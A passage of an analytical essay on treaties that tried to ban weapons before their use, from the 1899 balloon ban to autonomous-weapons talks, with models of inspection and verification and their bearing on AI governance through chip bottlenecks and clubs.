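The American policy on mirror organisms covers only research that American agencies fund. To bind rival governments, states need a treaty. Since 1899, they have tried several times to agree on a treaty before a weapon existed, or at least before armies had used it much.

| Agreement | First serious warning | Signed or adopted | In force | Parties | How members can check on one another |
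|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague ban on bombing from balloons | 1670 | 1899 | 1900 to 1905 | Most great powers, but not Britain | No procedure |
| Baruch Plan | 1944 | Never | Never | None | International ownership and inspection |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1958 | 1967 | 1967 | Nearly 120 | Visits to bases on the Moon |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 | 1972 | 1975 | Nearly 190 | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
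| Environmental Modification Convention | 1955 | 1977 | 1978 | Nearly 80 | A committee of experts, then complaints to the Security Council |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1986 | 1995 | 1998 | About 110 | No procedure |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2012 | Not yet | Not yet | None | Undecided |

The dates of the first warnings are a matter of judgement, because somebody has usually imagined a weapon long before anyone could build it.

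### Bombing from balloons

In 1670 the Italian Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi designed an airship, then concluded that God would never let one fly, because no city would be safe from fire dropped from above. Austria sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, with poor results. When Russia proposed a ban in 1899, delegates at the Hague peace conference first leaned towards a permanent one. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons were useless as weapons because nobody could steer them, but that a future aircraft able to hit a precise target might shorten wars and save lives.

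The ban also covered new methods similar to balloons, so it would have applied to the aeroplane, which the Wright brothers flew in 1903. It expired in 1905 before anyone had tested it. When the conference met again in 1907, airships had engines and could steer, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign a renewal. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. Between the world wars, activists campaigned unsuccessfully to put aviation itself under international control, but the idea returned with the atomic bomb.

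### The Baruch Plan

Niels Bohr proposed international control of the atomic bomb a year before anyone had tested one. In a memorandum of July 1944, he warned President Roosevelt of an arms race and urged the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but he had mostly convinced the president that he might be a security risk.

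Detailed planning began only after Hiroshima. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspection alone would not work, because the same materials serve reactors and bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own every uranium mine and do all the dangerous work. Countries could still run power stations with fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that no single country would hold all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages, and keep working on bombs until the authority existed.

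President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In a speech on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version was harsher than the report. Under it, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself in atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. Baruch also left mining and refining largely to private companies and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step.

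Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the others understood this as a veto.

#### Why it failed

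Control had to come in stages, and any order gave one side an advantage. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans could learn where Soviet uranium was, then abandon the plan and keep their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that under the plan it had to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

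Inspection was another obstacle. The Americans needed enough access to be sure there was no secret bomb programme, but Soviet leaders saw foreigners travelling freely around their country as a danger in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied the American government without threatening the Soviet one.

Neither government much wanted an agreement in any case. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and he likened its industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944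 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in just under five.

Policymakers also made mistakes. The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, which did not work. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He then made abolishing the veto his main issue, although critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, which a veto could not prevent.

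Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. This is convincing for 1946 but less certain for 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were allies and Stalin had not yet made the bomb his priority, though his distrust of foreign inspectors would have been an obstacle then too. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports one reading by Boudreaux and colleagues, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance.

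It is still remarkable that the only government with the most powerful weapon in history officially proposed to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think such radical ideas can become policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that normal politics has failed. In 1946, both conditions came from a world war and the destruction of two cities. If governments need a demonstration like that before they will consider strong controls, the controls will usually come after the technology, which is too late if the technology is a black ball.

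### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons existed before states banned them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited their use in war, though not their possession. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War. President Nixon renounced the American arsenal in November 1969. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable on the battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries. Britain had proposed a treaty, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971.

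The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The ban applies to these agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so when scientists developed a simple method of gene splicing in 1973, the convention already covered any weapon that might be made with it.

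Because the ban is defined by purpose, it is hard to evade with a new technique but also hard to verify. A laboratory that develops vaccines may hold the same germs as one that makes weapons, so inspectors would have to judge what the scientists intended. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

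The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty, began breaking it almost immediately. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. At its height the secret programme employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared to produce anthrax and smallpox by the tonne, and genetically modified bacteria to resist antibiotics.

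In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and outsiders could not inspect the site. Proof came from people inside the biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, by which time the violation had lasted nearly two decades.

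Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he visited former American weapons sites in late 1991 and found them abandoned. Inspections in the 1970s might therefore have removed one of the reasons for Soviet cheating as well as exposing it, although a government that wanted the weapons for their own sake would have continued.

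Members negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 the members agreed to try again.

The convention has some value. No government today openly claims the right to have biological weapons, whereas nine have nuclear weapons. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo and general political agreement against biological weapons seem to be limiting their spread, but that the risk may be growing. He contrasts them with chemical weapons, whose treaty has a fairly effective enforcement organization. A single secret programme like Biopreparat could cause a catastrophe with a contagious pathogen.

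### Space and the weather

Three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, President Eisenhower proposed reserving space for peaceful purposes. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that only pass through space. Members can visit one another's installations on the Moon, but the treaty gives them no right to inspect a satellite before its launch.

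No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Soviet Union came closest with a missile, deployed from 1969 to 1983, that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. The American government chose not to treat it as a violation of the 1967 treaty. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. Both superpowers gave up little in 1967, because missiles on the ground work better than bombs in orbit, which are expensive to maintain, hard to aim and over their targets only part of the time.

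The Environmental Modification Convention, usually called ENMOD, addresses a danger von Neumann predicted in 1955, that control of the climate would lead to new forms of warfare. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to muddy roads and slow supplies. Journalists and senators exposed the operation, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty. ENMOD bans hostile use of techniques that deliberately change natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood these words to mean several hundred square kilometres, several months, or serious harm to people or resources. Smaller operations stayed legal, as did all research and peaceful use.

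ENMOD's members can call a committee of experts to establish the facts, then complain to the Security Council, but they have never used this procedure. Maas credits treaties with ending American weather-control programmes, but the cloud seeding over Vietnam stopped five years before ENMOD opened for signature. Public exposure and disappointing results better explain why it stopped. The treaty may have discouraged later attempts, but there is no sign that any government was eager to make one.

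### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland warned about laser weapons that blind soldiers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a somewhat different device could destroy a person's retina from hundreds of metres away. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held meetings where experts described what permanent blindness would mean for the victims. The American government resisted a ban until 1995.

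States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, as an addition to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It prohibits using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not prohibit developing or possessing them, or blinding soldiers by accident when using lasers against equipment. In a statement Sandberg quotes, the ICRC said that production and spread of the weapon had "appeared imminent". It said the ban was the first since 1868, when states banned exploding bullets, to outlaw a militarily interesting weapon before it was used.

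The ICRC had good reason to think blinding lasers were close. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering one at arms fairs, and the American army was developing another that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The army cancelled it that autumn. Nobody has deployed blinding lasers on any scale since then. Sandberg notes, however, that armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, and that these may partly circumvent the protocol.

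Agreement was easier because the ban could be stated in one sentence, it did not restrict the more valuable military lasers, and soldiers found blinding lasers repugnant. These weapons also offered only a modest military advantage, because an army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments are trying to use the same convention against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and that month the American defence department issued its first policy on such weapons. Talks under the convention began in 2014. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement.

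Talks on autonomous weapons made slow progress. In 2021, Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules at the sixth review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (The Japan Times, 2021). Two years later, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The convention's members responded by agreeing to three more years of talks without a mandate to negotiate, which Stop Killer Robots criticised in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). That autumn, 164 states supported the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call there for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Support in the Assembly has therefore been broad from the start and has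 hardly changed.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Campaigners wanted the seventh review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to order negotiations on a binding protocol within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they asked states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects.

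The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed launching negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that Russian objections to the procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

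A treaty on autonomous weapons would no longer come fully before the technology. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes these weapons as already a reality, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example. Activists cited by CNA are more cautious, saying that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few places but that armies have not yet introduced them widely. Outsiders find such strikes hard to confirm because public information often does not show how far a person was involved. Anyone checking compliance with a treaty would face the same difficulty, since a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not.

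The laser protocol took nine years from the first warning to adoption and nearly three more to enter into force. It has already been 14 years since the first warning about autonomous weapons. If states adopted a protocol in 2028 and ratified it at the same speed, it would enter into force in 2031.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which let them avoid the consensus rule. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would create a norm but would not bind the main developers.

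### Do states ban only what they do not want?

A sceptic can explain most of this history by saying that states ban a weapon in advance when they see little use for it, and refuse or cheat when they want it. They banned bombing from balloons while balloons were useless for it, and several great powers withdrew once airships could steer. States had little interest in putting bombs in orbit or using unreliable rainmaking as a weapon, and the treaties against these have held. The Soviet Union wanted the atomic bomb and biological weapons, so it rejected the agreement on the first and broke the agreement on the second. The states that want autonomous weapons are holding up the current talks on them.

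This explanation is partly circular if the only evidence that a state did not want a weapon is that it agreed to a ban. We need evidence of demand from before the agreement, such as budgets, prototypes or sales. By that test, the blinding laser is the best counterexample, because at least two countries had developed one and a company was trying to sell it. The biological arsenal that the United States had spent decades building is a weaker counterexample, because Nixon renounced it before the treaty existed.

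Supporters of early bans reply that demand for a weapon can change. A weapon gains defenders as people invest in it, a pattern Collingridge observed in technology generally, and a ban that comes first can prevent this. On this view, the best time to sign a ban is while demand is low.

A variant of the stag hunt shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a weapon costs 3 to build. It is worth 2 to you if your rival does not have one, and 6 if your rival does, because you would then need to match it. If the chance that the rival will build is *x*, the weapon's expected worth to you is

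2(1 − *x*) + 6*x* = 2 + 4*x*

This exceeds the cost of 3 when *x* is more than 25 percent. If each side thinks the other is 30 percent likely to build, both will build a weapon that neither wanted for its own sake. If a treaty lowers that estimate to 20 percent, neither will build it. The sceptic would be right that neither side wanted the weapon when it signed, but the treaty would still have prevented it. Once one side has built the weapon, it is worth 6 to the other, and a treaty becomes much harder to get.

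If the weapon is worth 4 even to a country whose rival lacks it, then, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both sides will build it unless the treaty carries penalties. Stalin probably saw the atomic bomb in much this way. Early bans should therefore work best on weapons that countries want mainly because they fear others will get them.

The record gives this reply limited support. Blinding lasers fit it, since the protocol came just as production was about to begin and interest in the weapons has stayed low for 30 years. But soldiers may have found better uses for lasers, and we can't observe what would have happened without the ban. The balloon declaration counts against the reply, because it was in force when the aeroplane appeared and demand for bombing still grew. However, it was not a strong test, since the declaration had an expiry date and only a few years to take hold.

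Both sides can also cite autonomous weapons as evidence. Supporters of early bans can say that armies had little invested in these weapons when talks began in 2014, and that delay let demand grow. Sceptics can answer that the American defence department already had a policy permitting some development in 2012, so the powers that now resist a treaty would have resisted it then too. The American policy supports the sceptics' view, but it does not show how hard every government would have fought for a weapon that nobody yet had.

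### How well do treaties work in general?

Seven cases are too few for statistics, but researchers have also studied treaties of every kind. For the largest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, and found 224 studies. They combined the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies measured very different things, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty.

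Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some treaties did well on goals they were not written to serve. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, while the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which is supposed to protect children from exploitation, was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

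The team also compared how treaties hold their members to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is a bad sign for the Biological Weapons Convention and ENMOD, which rely on complaints, and for the laser protocol, which lacks even those. Larger negotiating forums also seemed to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because diplomats had to dilute the text until everyone could accept it. The talks on autonomous weapons are an extreme case, with 128 members and a consensus rule.

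One finding is more favourable to early bans. Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects. Those that started at ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started when the treaty took force found none. The team infers that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and that much of this change happens during negotiation. If so, it is unsurprising that the American army cancelled its laser rifle in the same season the protocol was adopted, nearly three years before the protocol took force.

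The review has serious limits as evidence about bans on future weapons:

- Statistical studies need outcomes that researchers can count across many countries, such as trade or child labour. A successful ban on a weapon nobody has built leaves them almost nothing to count.
- The review excludes treaties between two countries, and so the main arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.
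- Its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, was about health, so the team did not design its search around arms control.
- A z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A tiny effect in a huge sample can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties in the weaker fields may not have been studied rigorously, which doesn't mean they failed.

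The finding about enforcement may not mean that penalties cause good results, because countries may accept penalties mostly where they already intend to comply. Adding penalties can also keep out the countries a treaty most needs. Baruch's plan threatened violators with swift punishment and never got Soviet agreement, though by 1946 Stalin would probably have refused a milder plan as well.

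## When will rival states accept control?

Penalties deter cheating only if somebody can detect it, and detection often means letting a rival's inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that those inspectors would learn about more than cheating. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could often save money by agreeing on the outcome an arms race would produce instead of running the race, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman point out that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't explain why states refuse to calm that fear by giving their rivals enough access.

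### How much inspection a deal needs

In their model, one state (call it the builder) might develop a weapon, and a rival (the inspector) wants to prevent it. In each round the builder can make a secret attempt. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out at once, and the builder can demand better terms. If it fails, the inspector may or may not notice. Under a deal, the inspector rewards the builder for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches the builder trying. Let

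- *S* be what the two sides together save by having a deal instead of a war or an arms race, which is the most the inspector can offer as a reward
- *G* be how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than if the inspector caught and punished it
- *k* be the cost of an attempt
- *λ* be the chance that an attempt succeeds in one round
- *τ* be the chance that the inspector notices a failed attempt

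Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the deal deters cheating when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. The bracketed term is the chance that the deal ends, because the attempt succeeds or because it fails and the inspector notices. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum *τ* the transparency requirement.

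Inspections may also show the inspector where the builder is weak. Let *T* be the total value of peace to both sides, *W* what the inspector could get by attacking with everything it has learned, and *R* what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. No division of the benefits can keep both sides in the deal unless

*W* + *R* ≤ *T*

This is the security requirement.

Suppose peace is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the two sides fight. The inspector gets 70, the builder gets 20, and the war destroys the other 10, so *S* is 10. With the weapon, the builder would get 80, so *G* is 60. An attempt uses up 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success. The builder gains nothing by cheating if (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 10 is at least 0.1 × 60 − 1, so the inspector must notice at least 44 percent of failed attempts.

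If the builder instead expelled the inspectors and armed, it could expect 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 − 1, or 25. The deal therefore survives only if attacking is worth no more than 75 to the inspector. Attacking is already worth 70 without any inspections, so what the inspectors learn can add at most 5. If each ten-point rise in *τ* adds half a point to the value of attacking, even complete openness is safe. If it adds two points, the builder cannot safely let *τ* rise above 25 percent, and no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides. (The leak also raises the 44 percent somewhat, because an inspector that could attack more effectively will offer less for compliance.)

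Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections reveal only whether the builder is arming, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gets only what it would have got without a deal. But they assume that little arming can happen before the other side can react. If an attempt in the example had a 30 percent chance of success, the expected gain from cheating would be 17, more than the 10 the builder stood to lose, and even perfect detection would not deter the builder. Technologies that depend on one sudden breakthrough may pose this problem, so an agreement would have to restrict the work that leads up to the breakthrough.

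The model also suggests that complete bans are hard to achieve, and most advance agreements are complete bans. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret bombs matter much more when there should be none.

### Three arms races

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of an agency that hid weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the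 obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the builder in their model keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because secrecy still helps it in a fight. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden weapon than it seems.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since the ships took years to build and spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, so France insisted on inspectors. Allied inspectors had shown in defeated Germany that close supervision worked. But the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped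 trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

Better inspections rescued one Cold War arms deal. In talks from 1980 to 1983 on banning medium-range missiles, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections in their own factories either. When talks resumed, the Americans proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals wanted secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

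According to Coe and Vaynman, these three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not that fear of exposure caused the spending. The interwar and Cold War cases are more convincing than the Iraq case because officials on several sides wrote down that inspections would expose them. The Iraq case depends on a less certain assumption, that the United States would have left a disarmed Saddam in power.

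### Which technologies are easiest to inspect?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the conflict between detection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. *Integration* is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means they will see more secrets when they do.

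Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits with close inspection: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, space weapons after 1970 |

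They call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". The only agreement among its five episodes is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The ease of controlling a technology can change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space exploration. American satellites could locate the sites but not show what they were for, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos, and the superpowers agreed to limit them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the visible separation of military missiles from space rockets. Both changes happened in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

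Space technology became harder to control as its uses grew. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle.

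Vaynman and Volpe's scheme covers nuclear enrichment, chemical plants, pathogen research and software, though not always at that level of detail.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely used? | Basis for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear enrichment | No | Narrowly | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Chemical plants | No | Narrowly by armies, widely by industry | Vaynman and Volpe |
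| Pathogen research | No | Fairly narrowly | Inferred from their criteria |
| Software | No | Almost everywhere | Inferred from their criteria |

The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, but inspectors who visit it learn little about a country's armed forces. Inspections of chemical plants could reveal more, so chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets when governments negotiated the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

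The other two placements are open to dispute. Vaynman and Volpe put all biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. Research on dangerous pathogens is a small part of biotechnology, and few industries depend directly on that research, so states might tolerate inspections of it more easily than inspections of biotechnology in general. It is still much harder to find than enrichment, because it can be done in small laboratories with ordinary equipment. The only software they classify is cyber weapons, which they also put in the dead zone. Civilian software is even more widespread, and a copy of a program can move from one use to another almost instantly. They expect AI to be in the dead zone too, and suggest that states regulate what others do with it instead of what they possess. But a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

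Technologies tend to be used more widely as they get cheaper, which favours early agreements. Missiles are a partial exception, because waiting made it easier to tell their uses apart. The scheme is also a limited guide to the future, because Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology as high or low by their own judgement, and only five episodes support the pessimism about the dead zone. They also excluded components such as microprocessors, so their results cannot show whether states could control a dangerous technology through its parts.

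### Sovereignty

Even a harmless inspection limits a government's control over its own territory, but governments have accepted inspections when they got something in return. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to steal industrial secrets. They also recognized that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

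States can also leave their most sensitive sites out of an agreement. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018, provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspecting the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included them.

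Better verification can make sovereignty less of an obstacle. States can monitor each other by satellite without permission, and a neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state had complied. But the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq, who were also supposed to be neutral. Sensors are best at detecting large objects that look different from civilian ones, so they help least with the technologies that are hardest to control.

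### Unequal gains and shared fear

Some critics think rivals want such different things that no agreement can serve them both. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its opponents want to overturn the existing order. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, a deal with good enough monitoring works even if one side is hostile, because it doesn't rely on trust. The two sides also don't have to gain equally. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments have always pursued several aims at once, including their own advantage, and that the Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

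But the model starts with two states that are already bargaining. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Shared fear is one reason they might. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both worried that such challenges could lead to war between them. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

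Mutual vulnerability came after both sides had the bomb, which is discouraging for governance in advance. Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, so the parity that makes a deal attractive may also make delay most dangerous. Shared fear might come earlier with a technology that endangers its own maker.

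### Cheap copying and bottlenecks

A rule that binds governments achieves little if anyone can copy the technology. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security. In a study Hatz summarizes, Toby Ord concludes that similar secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind.

The best answer is to control something that people cannot copy. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. A few large plants make the material slowly, and they are hard to disguise. Assembling a bomb is a small job that a state could hide at any of many military bases, under cover of ordinary explosives tests. When a few suppliers control such a bottleneck, only they have to agree. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have applied the idea to AI by restricting exports of advanced chips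 and the machines that make them.

Supply bottlenecks can ease over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training an AI system to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in six years, and controls on large purchases of chips would no longer catch it. The paper adds that restricting general-purpose inputs also denies them to people with legitimate uses. States cut off from a supply also have a reason to develop their own. Controlling a bottleneck may therefore delay the spread of a technology by only a few years, though that can be long enough to put a defence in place.

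### Weak enforcement and clubs

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States seldom acts on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It says the United States keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Exposing a cheat may also reveal how the accuser found out and make later cheating harder to detect.

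In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can enforce an arms control deal without a world police force. If one side cheats, the deal ends and the other side arms or attacks, which it has its own reasons to do. In theory, this answers the complaint that nobody can enforce such deals, but it assumes that governments respond to the evidence they have. This kind of enforcement also works badly for a technology that a state can use decisively before its rivals react.

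A club of willing states can add exclusion as a milder penalty. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. A club can start before everyone agrees, and valuable benefits give outsiders a reason to join.

A club's obvious weakness is that the most dangerous rival may stay outside. The club can slow that rival only if it controls something the rival needs, so clubs and bottlenecks work best together. Excluded countries may also see the club as an attempt to keep them behind. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a United Nations estimate that in 2024 only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries belonged to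 none.

### Slow talks and sudden crises

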